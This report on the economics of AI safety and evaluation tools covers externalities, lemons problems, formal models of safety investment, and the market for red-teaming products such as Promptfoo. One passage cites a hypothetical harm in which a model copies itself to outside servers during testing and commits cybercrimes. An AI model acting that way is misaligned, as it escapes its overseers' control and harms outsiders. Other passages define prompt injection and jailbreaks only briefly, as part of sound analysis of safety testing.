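# Market demand and public procurement for AI safety and evaluation tools

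## Who pays for AI safety and who benefits

AI safety tools, also called safety tooling, are software and services that test, monitor or constrain AI systems to reduce harm. A bank might buy a filter that stops its chatbot from repeating customers' account details. Filters and rules of this kind are called guardrails. A company that trains large models might hire specialists to attack a model before release and report what they got it to do, which is called red-teaming. Safety tooling also includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, and audits. Many sellers also offer assurance, which means measuring whether a system or its maker meets stated criteria and telling other people the result.

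Buyers fall into two broad groups. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers, a much larger and more varied group, use AI systems in their own products or work. Either can test in-house or pay a third-party evaluator, meaning one outside the organisation whose system is being tested. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated their value added at about £1 billion in 2024, though independent third parties made up a fairly small part of the market.

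A company normally buys a tool when it expects to gain more than the tool costs. But much of the gain from a safety tool can go to people who had no part in buying it.

### Where the benefit goes

A bank that buys a filter to stop leaks of account details gets most of the benefit itself, because a leak would bring fines and angry customers. The same is true of a company that buys a test to catch its chatbot's wrong answers before a customer acts on them, so tools like these need little outside help to find buyers.

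Testing whether a model will help someone write malware protects the malware's potential victims, few of whom are the developer's customers. Monitoring for loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop or correct, also protects mostly outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Both a malware victim's loss and the protection potential victims get from a test somebody else paid for are externalities.

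Some safety work produces shared knowledge, such as an open benchmark (a standard set of test problems that anyone can run) or a published method for detecting deceptive answers from a model. Everyone who uses this knowledge benefits, including competitors of whoever paid for the work.

A single AI product can harm both its customers and people who never bought it. Trout (2025), who works at an AI insurer, divides accidents by whether the victim is a customer in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Harms to customers include a consumer taking bad advice from a model and a firm's hired AI coding agent introducing a bug that shuts down a core technology platform, although that shutdown would also hurt many people who bought nothing from the agent's maker. Harms to outsiders include a model reproducing a stranger's copyrighted work and a model copying itself to outside servers during testing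 and committing cybercrimes. Trout reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that markets do a better job on harm to customers, because customers who expect trouble pay less or go elsewhere. Outsiders have no purchase to withhold, and even customers have less influence when they can't tell how safe a product is.

### The market failure argument

The *International AI Safety Report* applies this reasoning to the whole industry. Yoshua Bengio chairs this scientific review, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. For example, when an AI system makes non-consensual intimate imagery possible, victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Bengio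 and colleagues argue that companies have the least reason to invest in prevention where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Two other things make it worse on their account. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. And it is unclear who is legally responsible, since a single harm can involve a model developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user. (Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models part of that chain formally.)

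The argument that AI developers underinvest in safety rests more on theory than on direct evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lacked direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it relied on economic theory and studies of other fields. It also noted that companies have a selfish reason to be careful, because releasing a risky model can lose them their users' trust. That incentive is limited, however, because a company's reputation depends partly on its industry's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as the kind of event that sets back careful and careless firms alike. A developer that prevents such an accident also protects the business of its rivals, who don't pay for that protection.

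### Why safety is only partly a public good

A good is public if it is hard to exclude people who don't pay for it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It contrasts these with private goods such as oil; with fish stocks, which are open to all but run out; and with "club goods" such as satellite networks, which many people can share but whose owner can restrict access.

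Public goods invite free riding, or benefiting from what others paid for without contributing. If one developer spends a year finding a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and publishes it, its competitors can copy it the following week. Each developer wants the work done but would rather someone else did it, so the industry does too little of it.

AI safety is only partly a public good. Blomquist and colleagues apply the label mainly to knowledge and to the safety that results from it. The computing power, money and specialists that produce this knowledge are scarce, and a red-teamer working on one company's model is unavailable to other companies during that time. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work, which gives companies and countries a reason to keep some of it to themselves. A private test suite sold by subscription is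 a club good, and the bank's filter is largely a private good.

Even an open benchmark does not fully fit the definition of a public good, because use by some can make it less useful to others. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, which makes a high score less informative about the model. Brundage and colleagues list this contamination among the weaknesses of current testing, and they want auditors to keep some methods private for a similar reason.

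Public goods can also be provided without a government. Trout describes how American car insurers jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and publishes crashworthiness ratings. Three large insurers held 80 percent of the market, so they could agree to split the cost, which millions of drivers could not have done. Frontier AI also has only a few large companies, so a similar arrangement is conceivable, though these companies compete with each other on the product being evaluated.

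### A test worth doing that nobody buys

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI coding agent, and testing it thoroughly costs $100,000. The test would save the company $60,000 in expected losses (possible losses weighted by their probability) from refunds, repairs and lost customers. It would also remove a 1-in-100 chance that the agent does $9 million of damage to the systems of people with no connection to the company, which is worth $90,000 to them in expectation.

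The benefits total $150,000, which is $50,000 more than the test costs, so it is worth doing. But the company would spend $100,000 to save $60,000, so it doesn't buy the test. In principle, the outsiders could contribute the missing $40,000 and still come out well ahead, but they don't know that they are the ones who would benefit, and each would do best to let the others pay.

If the company is fully liable for damage to outsiders, the test saves it $150,000, so it buys the test. Partial liability can be enough, since the company will buy once it expects to pay for four-ninths of the outside damage ($40,000 of the $90,000). But if victims can trace and prove only a third of that damage, the test is worth just $90,000 to the company, and it won't buy it. The same happens if the company has only $3 million, because a court can't collect the other $6 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.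 Trout reports strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof firms take less care, and the problem grows with the size of the possible disaster.

A $40,000 subsidy cuts the price to $60,000, where the company breaks even, so a slightly larger subsidy would lead it to buy. The weakness is that the government will also pay companies that would have bought the test anyway.

A mandate requires the company to test regardless of its own cost-benefit calculation. This works if the regulator's estimates of the costs and benefits are roughly right. But if a second company's agent poses only $20,000 in expected damage to outsiders, the test costs $100,000 and brings $80,000 in benefits, so the same rule wastes $20,000.

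For the original company, all three bring the same total gain. They differ in who foots the bill:

| | Does the company buy? | Company | Outsiders | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full liability | Yes | −$40,000 | +$90,000 | 0 |
| $40,000 subsidy | Just barely | 0 | +$90,000 | −$40,000 |
| Mandate | It must | −$40,000 | +$90,000 | 0 |

### When buyers can't tell a good test from a bad one

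Sellers of AI systems and evaluations usually know more than their buyers, a problem called information asymmetry. A developer knows what data went into its model and what went wrong during development, while its customers mostly don't. An evaluator knows how thoroughly it tested the model, but its client often has only the report to go on.

Suppose half the evaluators selling the $100,000 test do it properly, while the other half run a shallow version that costs them $20,000 and catches nothing, and the reports look alike. The company now has an even chance of getting a useful test, so a test is worth only $30,000 to it, half the earlier figure. It will pay up to $70,000 with the $40,000 subsidy, or up to $75,000 with full liability, and neither covers the cost of a proper test. Careful evaluators therefore leave the market, which makes a useful test less likely and lowers the price again.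 Under the mandate, the company has to buy a test, so it buys the $20,000 one. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using the example of used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons".

Buyers of AI safety tests learn from experience more slowly than buyers in many other markets. If a disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, about 99 of every 100 companies that bought a worthless test will not have one, and they will look just like the companies that bought a good test.

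There are signs that buyers in the real market struggle to judge quality. The UK government calls the quality of assurance goods and services "currently unclear", and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. Bengio and colleagues find that benchmarks vary widely in quality and that their validity is hard to judge. Certificates can be just as hard to judge from outside. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and steering customers to auditors who approved everything. Delve called the whistleblower's post misleading and inaccurate, according to The American Bazaar. The charge remains an allegation, but if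 it is true, customers who relied on those certificates may face the legal risk.

A developer that needs a clean report to show its customers may shop around for a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for the favour of the firms they audit drift towards rubber-stamping, as they say financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. Developers also face a lemons problem, because careless ones make similar safety claims while spending less on safety work than careful ones.

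Better labels may help buyers choose AI systems. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could hand decisions to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of them deliberately poor. Without quality information, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little over ten rounds. An accuracy score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, even though it left out a second aspect of quality. These results may not apply to companies hiring evaluators, because the participants were individuals choosing an AI system and the scores they saw were true. In the market for evaluations, somebody has to check the scores, which is the job of accreditation bodies. The UK government considered accrediting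 assurance firms but decided that the market was not mature enough yet.

### What governments can do about it

Liability rules make companies pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance provides money for damages that a firm couldn't pay itself, and charges the firm a yearly premium for the risk of an unlikely disaster. Subsidies lower the price of safety tooling. Mandates require companies to test their systems or submit to an audit. A technology-forcing standard, like those regulators used for car emissions, sets a deadline for meeting a legal performance requirement that existing technology can't meet at acceptable cost. Disclosure and accreditation rules help buyers tell good evaluators from bad.

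The remaining instruments use the government's own budget. In conditional purchasing, a public buyer buys AI only if the seller meets safety or testing terms. In direct purchasing, a public body buys safety tools, evaluations or safety research. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set specification.

The best way to pay for AI safety depends on who benefits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) combines public provision of shared infrastructure for checking AI output with liability for rare, extreme risks. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* urges governments to review their procurement and funding so that both support assurance. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in government contracts, especially in health and defence, and see them as a middle way between an industry-wide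 mandate and doing nothing. They note that such requirements bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and some frontier developers don't.

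## A model of how much safety AI firms will pay for

A company that sells an AI product has to decide how much safety work to do. It chooses how many attacks to try on its chatbot and how many examples of good refusals to train it on, and it stops when one more test or example would cost more than it saves. That point depends on who else is working on the same system and how strong the competition is. Tsoy, of INSAIT at Sofia University, models this decision for a market where one company trains a language model and several competing companies build products on it.

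### One firm protecting itself

The formula at the centre of Tsoy's model comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. Call the chance that an attack succeeds v, the loss at stake L and the money spent z. In one version of their model, spending z cuts the chance of a breach from v to

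v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how well the spending works. The firm wants to minimise its remaining expected loss plus z, so its best choice is

z = ((vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

Suppose a firm expects to lose $400,000 if it spends nothing on safety, and its first $100,000 of spending would halve the risk (v = 1, β = 1, α = 0.00001). Then it should spend exactly $100,000. A second $100,000 would cut the risk only from a half to a third of its original level, which saves about $67,000. If the expected loss were $100,000 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

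Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended this ceiling to many other formulas. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case where the firm may need to spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss.

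These results include only the firm's own loss. If the same breach also costs outsiders $400,000, the best amount to spend for the firm and outsiders combined is about $183,000, but the firm still spends $100,000.

### One provider and its competing clients

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same language model for customer service. An agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty. The agency can train the model further on its own data, or pay the provider for a safer one. Events happen in four stages:

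1. The provider chooses how much safety data to train on.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each client adds safety data of its own.
4. The clients choose how much to sell, and compete.

Everyone anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the stages in reverse. In the last stage, clients choose quantities and the market sets prices (Cournot competition). A client's price is 1, minus the amount it sells per customer, minus γ times what its rivals sell. γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one client's product substitutes for another's.

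Without AI, each unit costs a client a_0 to make. With AI, it costs

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

plus the fee. Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The client's own safety data is k, the provider's is n, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. This is Gordon and Loeb's formula with data in place of dollars, although Tsoy takes it from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI errors decline with more training data.

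The exponent ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfers to the client's product. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the client's own.

| Other symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, M | Number of client firms; number of customers |
| λ, λ_p | Cost of one safety example to a client; to the provider |
| t, w | Fee per unit; provider's cost of running the model per unit |
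| φ | Provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | Saving from AI per unit: a_0 − a − w |
| Q | A client's sales with a perfectly trained model: M(1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1)). Tsoy writes this as Mq* |
| A | How fast a client's profit falls as its cost per unit rises |
| B | How fast a client's profit falls as the fee rises: Q for a subscription, A for a fee per token (a token is a short piece of text) |

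In the basic version, only clients pay for accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, noting that it is hard to hold the provider of a defective AI model liable under product-liability rules.

### Why competing clients spend more

A client adds data until the next example saves only what it costs. Its accident losses are Ab / (k + n^ρ)^β, so one more example saves βAb / (k + n^ρ)^(β+1). Setting this equal to λ gives the client's target level of safety:

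k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The client adds the difference between k_m and the provider's contribution, n^ρ. If that contribution already exceeds k_m, the client adds nothing.

Competition enters through A:

A = 2Q(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

With two clients and γ = 0.5, A is 1.07Q, so a client that cuts its cost by a cent per unit gains slightly more than a cent on each of its Q units, because it also wins sales from its rival. The rival loses 0.27Q, so the industry gains 0.80Q. Customers also gain because prices fall. Tsoy calls the sum of all profits and customers' gains market welfare.

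| Gain from a lower unit cost, in units of Q | Two clients, γ = 0.5 | Ten clients, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| To the client itself | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| To the whole industry | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| To market welfare | 1.40 | 1.10 |

With ten close competitors, nearly all of a client's gain comes at its rivals' expense. Each client still has to keep up, so they all spend heavily on safety and mostly cancel out each other's advantage. If β = 1, their target is 2.9 times the level that maximises industry profit and 23 percent above the best level for market welfare. The target for the two clients in the first column is 15 percent above the level that maximises industry profit and 13 percent below the best level for market welfare.

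Clients overshoot the welfare level when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. This never happens with two clients, but with ten it happens when γ is above about 0.42.

More competition does not necessarily make products safer. In the crowded market, each client sells about a quarter as much as in the two-client market, so it gains less from preventing accidents and its target k_m is 38 percent lower, other things equal. Competition makes clients spend more than their joint profits justify, but thin margins also give them less reason to spend.

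In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by contrast, companies that deploy AI check its output too little, because others can use the precedents, tools and knowledge that one company's checking produces, and because the company bears only part of the harm to society when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, a client's training helps only its own product. Both models could be right about different goods, and companies might overspend on tuning their own chatbots while underspending on methods that everyone can copy.

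### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider doesn't pay for accidents, so it earns money from safety only through fees. A safer model saves each client money, and the provider can bargain for a share of the saving. But by then it has already paid for the training and can't make the clients share that cost, which economists call a hold-up problem.

While clients are still adding data of their own, the provider chooses

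n_s = (m × (φQ/B) × ρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

The optimal investment for the industry has the same formula without φQ/B. With subscription fees, φQ/B equals φ, so if both φ and ρ are 0.5, the provider invests 0.5², or a quarter, of the optimum. Fees per token reduce investment further because they raise the client's cost on every sale. With the same φ and ρ, the provider then invests 22 percent of the optimum in the two-client market above and 9 percent in the ten-client one. Each client bargains alone, although the clients would be better off if they jointly paid for more investment.

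A hypothetical market shows what this costs. Ten clients pay subscriptions, and each has a target of 1,000 examples (k_m = 1,000, with β = 1 and φ and ρ still 0.5). Collecting an example costs a client $100 and the provider $1. The provider collects 62,500 examples, which are worth as much to each client as 250 of its own, so each client collects another 750. The provider and clients together spend $812,500. If the provider collected 250,000 examples instead, each client would need to collect only 500, and the total would be $750,000.

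As long as clients make up the difference, the provider's underinvestment in safety wastes money but doesn't make the product more dangerous.

If the provider does so much that clients add nothing, it alone determines how safe the products are. It then chooses

n_b = (m × (φQ/B) × ρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

With a subscription and φ = 0.5, the provider acts as if lower costs were worth half of A. In the two-client market that is 0.53Q, less than the 0.80Q that lower costs are worth to the industry, so the provider does too little to reduce them and products are less safe. In the ten-client market it is 0.83Q, which is more than would maximize industry profit but less than would maximize market welfare.

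In Tsoy's extension, having more providers lowers the fees but does not solve the problem. A client with a good alternative keeps more of the gain from AI, but the gain from an extra safety example stays the same. The extension assumes that switching is costly, since otherwise providers would undercut each other until they made no surplus and left the market. If clients move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, safety is generally lower because no provider adds safety data on their behalf.

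### What each regulation changes

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the same ten clients, with made-up rules and subsidies.

| Policy | Provider's examples | Each client's own examples | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62,500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Minimum of 1,200 for clients | 62,500 | 950 | 1,200 |
| Audit requiring 250,000 from the provider | 250,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fines that double b | 62,500 | 1,164 | 1,414 |
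| Subsidy halving clients' data cost | 15,625 | 1,289 | 1,414 |
| Subsidy halving the provider's data cost | 250,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

A minimum for clients has no effect unless it exceeds 1,000, the level they would choose without it. Above that, safety rises, and the provider never responds by investing less. If the minimum is too high, clients may stop using AI. In the earlier two-client market with β = 1, a minimum up to about 15 percent above the clients' own target would also increase market welfare.

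The provider audit saves money overall but doesn't raise the safety level. The provider spends another $187,500 and recovers $125,000 through higher fees, so it is $62,500 worse off, while the clients are $125,000 better off. The audit would have to require more than a million examples to raise the safety level, and the cost might drive the provider out of the market.

Fines raise safety at the companies' expense. The client subsidy has the same effect on safety, but costs the government about $645,000. It also makes the provider cut back, because cheap data makes clients less willing to pay for the provider's. The provider subsidy costs $125,000 and eliminates the waste but doesn't raise safety, though it would if clients had stopped adding data. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

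Regulators could also make the provider liable. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving part of the clients' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability to what already exists increases investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes AI less profitable, and investment may fall.

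By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues from the economics of accident law that when several parties can reduce harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability leads that party to underinvest in safety. The conclusions differ because Tsoy's result assumes that the provider and client can bargain over the client's safety work as well as the fee. If they can't write that work into a contract, or can't check it, it matters more who is liable.

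### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain, in which a "generalist" develops the technology, a "specialist" adapts it, and the two share the revenue. It finds that a minimum standard can make products less safe.

In the worked example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the two companies split revenue equally and each adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

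Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. If the split stayed equal, the generalist could add no safety and let the specialist supply the full 0.49. The specialist would still make a tiny profit, so it would accept this, and the generalist's profit would rise to 0.245. The bargain therefore changes so that the generalist takes about 88 percent of revenue and adds 0.245 of the safety, while the specialist makes no profit. Total safety falls to 0.49.

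Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some standard just below the unregulated level backfires, but a standard at or above that level cannot backfire. They also show that regulating both companies can help everyone. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would like to promise this much work, but without a rule the specialist would cut back once the generalist had done its part.

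Tsoy finds that standards do not backfire, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The equations suggest a more specific explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist normally adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a generalist that does less on safety ends up sharing in a worse product. A minimum standard forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, which gives the generalist a reason to do less. In Tsoy's model, clients already make up the shortfall without a standard, so a weak standard gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

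The two papers' models also differ in how payment is set. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies agree on a share of revenue before anyone invests, so the generalist doesn't pay for the work it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's, the provider bargains after investing, over the client's gains net of the client's training costs, so the provider's fee falls if it cuts corners. Backfiring would be more likely under contracts that fix a revenue share before a model exists than under fees renegotiated after each release. A standard below current practice doesn't make products safer in either paper's model.

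### Harm outside the model

Tsoy's results are theoretical, and the paper does not estimate b, β or ρ from real markets. It also assumes that audits work and that fines are large enough to make companies comply. Companies in the model know how much safety work others have already done, which rules out the lemons problem.

The formulas are approximations that work when AI changes a client's costs only slightly. In the two-client market, b + δ has to be far below 75 percent of 1 − a − w, the gap between the most a customer would pay and the cost of a unit. In the ten-client market, b + δ has to be far below 12 percent of that gap. So the finding that competition leads to heavy overspending is least reliable in markets with many clients where AI saves a lot of money.

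That finding also depends on using market welfare, which leaves out direct harm to consumers, such as a traveller's losses from following bad advice. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety usually rises. It can fall if training prevents little of the harm, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them and more accidents happen.

If training can prevent all of the added harm, the ten clients no longer overspend once accidents cause consumers 56 cents of uncompensated harm for every dollar they cost the client. If the harm to consumers is any greater, the clients spend too little, even though they compete fiercely. The same calculation would apply to harm to outsiders that grows with sales.

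Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that follow scaling laws. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because they assume that a firm cares only about its average loss, which is unrealistic when one loss could ruin the firm. For a judgment-proof client, b also stops growing once damages exceed what the client owns.

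## What businesses buy: testing tools, certificates and insurance

The client companies in Tsoy's model pay for safety only as long as it saves them more than it costs. Real buyers of AI testing tools seem to behave similarly, mostly buying protection against failures that would cost them money. They have an extra reason to buy when security concerns delay a product launch.

### A free testing tool with a paid version

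Promptfoo is one of the most widely used of these tools. Its co-founder Ian Webster previously led a team at the chat service Discord that built language-model features for 200 million users. Ordinary security scanners couldn't detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, or catch a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to give. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster wrote an open-source tool on nights and weekends, then launched a company around it in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo.

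In the simplest use of Promptfoo, a developer writes a file of prompts, expected answers and scoring rules, and the tool runs the prompts and scores the replies. The developer can repeat the test after changing the model or the instructions to see whether anything got worse, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) explains.

Red-teaming software attacks an application by sending it messages as a user would. It records each attack that works and uses the result to write a better one. It might find that a customer-service bot reveals the contents of a database, or that a homework tutor gives political opinions. Failures like these would embarrass the company that runs the application or lose it customers.

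According to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, the free version of its testing tool has all the evaluation features, works with every model provider, and allows 10,000 probes a month (a probe is one request to the system under test). Paying customers negotiate a price and get more probes, continuous monitoring, a shared dashboard for security and compliance, control over which employees can see what, and guaranteed support. Another paid version runs entirely on the customer's own servers, for companies that want to keep their data in-house.

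Promptfoo gives away a testing tool that is close to a public good, so a company with one chatbot can test it for free. It charges for related private goods, which large companies buy to run tests across many teams and to keep records that they can show to a manager or an auditor.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, thought customers wanted tests so that they could launch products. In *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (July 2025), they called security the biggest obstacle for businesses that wanted to release generative AI applications. They mentioned fines under the European Union's AI Act only near the end.

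Promptfoo's figures for how many businesses used its tool are less precise than they look. The July announcement gives the number of Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) running the tool in production as "more than 30" in one place and "40+" in another. Eight months later, Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that teams at more than 25 percent of the Fortune 500 relied on it, which would be more than 125 companies. They also reported that 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 did so each month.

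Some of that growth may come from a looser definition, because a company that runs the platform in production has decided to adopt it, while a "team" that relies on Promptfoo could be three engineers using the free version. Neither announcement gives revenue or the number of paying customers. The figures are good evidence that large companies want to test their AI applications, but weak evidence of how much they will pay.

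### Promptfoo after its sale to OpenAI

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its tests into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. The companies did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives an earlier valuation of $86 million, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $119 million, though both cite the PitchBook database.

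Since OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a bank that uses the tool to test a chatbot built on an OpenAI model now relies on a test owned by the model's developer. OpenAI would like its customers' tests to go well, and it can decide which new attacks Promptfoo's staff work on and how soon a weakness in an OpenAI model becomes a standard test. The Next Web reported that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. Those teams now depend on a competitor to maintain the tool.

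The founders promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting many model providers, and so far OpenAI has kept that promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own product, Evals, and directed Evals users to Promptfoo. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) found in November that Promptfoo had a recent release and still had the permissive MIT licence and the same free allowance.

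The licence is the best safeguard, because anyone unhappy with OpenAI's management can copy the code and develop it separately. But somebody would have to pay for that work, and the attacks would need updating as models change. Some of the red-teaming features also need a model to write and grade the attacks. Promptfoo provides a limited amount of this for free, but a copy of the code would not include that service.

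A company fixing its own chatbot has little reason to care who owns a testing tool, since it can see the failures for itself. Ownership matters more if the company shows the results to a customer, an insurer or a regulator, who may not trust a test owned by the model's developer.

### Why security companies are buying AI-security startups

Cybersecurity companies have bought many AI-security startups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight such deals in the 18 months to autumn 2025, worth "upwards of $2.0 billion", though the prices it lists, several of them estimates, add up to more than $2.5 billion. The listed prices range from about $105 million for Tenable's purchase of Apex Security to $650 million for Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI.

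Forrester thinks the buyers wanted specialist staff and a faster route to market. Above all, none wanted to be the only big security vendor with nothing to offer on AI. The startups had reason to sell early because customer budgets were tight and each country had different rules. The prices therefore reflect competition between vendors and hopes about future sales, as well as what customers were already buying.

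The acquisitions have continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for November reports that CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI for a reported $400 million and Dreadnode for $95 million. Fiddler AI monitors and explains the behaviour of AI agents, and Dreadnode tests models and agents for weaknesses. Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August, and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI the same month, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

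Few testing tools now come from companies that do only testing. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming products. Zscaler owns one, Anaconda owns another, and CrowdStrike is buying a third and has also agreed to buy Zscaler. Among the open-source tools, Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent maintain one each, and ETH Zurich and the UK's AI Security Institute provide two others.

A security company has less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI, because it doesn't usually sell the model it tests. Its customers may also find testing easier to adopt as part of software they already have. But Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) warns that consolidation may stifle innovation and leave customers with products that no longer meet their needs. Bundling also makes demand harder to measure, because a company that renews its firewall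 subscription may get an AI filter it didn't ask for.

Testing is also merging with the certification business. In November, Vanta, whose software helps companies prepare for security certification, agreed to buy Pillar Security, which tests and guards AI agents. Customers will be able to get testing and certification paperwork from one vendor, which is convenient but leaves more problems for the outside auditor to catch.

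### How much businesses spend

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, an 83 percent increase, and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 total includes $508 million for protecting AI applications and $433 million for controlling how employees use AI. It also includes $275 million for governance platforms, which track a company's AI systems and check them against its rules, and $251 million for gateways, which manage traffic between applications and models. Nearly half the total, $1.37 billion, falls under "other".

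These growth rates imply spending of about $1.5 billion in 2025. The eight acquisitions on Forrester's list therefore cost more than customers spent that year on products in Gartner's category.

The market is tiny compared with AI as a whole. Gartner (2026) forecast in May that AI spending would total $2.6 trillion in 2026, so businesses spend about $1 on securing AI for every $900 they spend on AI. Excluding data centres and other infrastructure, which account for more than half of the total, the ratio is about $1 to $410.

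The May forecast also gives a much larger figure, $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity". Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that 94.5 percent of this is for security products that use AI to defend a company's systems in general. The remainder is about $2.8 billion, in line with the August forecast. Treating the full $51.3 billion as spending on making AI secure therefore overstates that spending 18-fold.

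Even the $2.8 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI safety. Much of that money protects the buyer's own data, and it is unclear how much also protects people outside the company. The figure also leaves out tests that a company's own engineers run with free software, such as the free version of Promptfoo.

Forecasts for AI governance software differ by more than a factor of ten. In February, Gartner expected $492 million of spending on governance platforms in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion by 2030. Two commercial forecasts fall in between, one from 360iResearch's *AI Governance Market by Component, Governance Layers, Organization Size, Deployment, End-Use* and one from Technavio's *AI Governance Tools Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026). The figures marked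 "about" in the table are calculated from the forecasters' growth rates.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Starting point | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February | AI governance platforms | $492 million (2026) | Over $1 billion |
| 360iResearch | AI governance | $1.11 billion (2024) | $1.74 billion |
| Technavio | AI governance tools | About $1.1 billion (2025) | About $8.1 billion |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $3.3 billion (2024) | $15.8 billion |

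The main reason is probably that they count different products. Gartner describes a platform that combines an inventory, risk management and compliance checks. Forrester includes software that keeps models accurate and reduces bias, and expects tools for data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge with this software. Directories also differ in what they count. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) includes only comprehensive providers, so it leaves out vendors whose only product is a tool for evaluating models.

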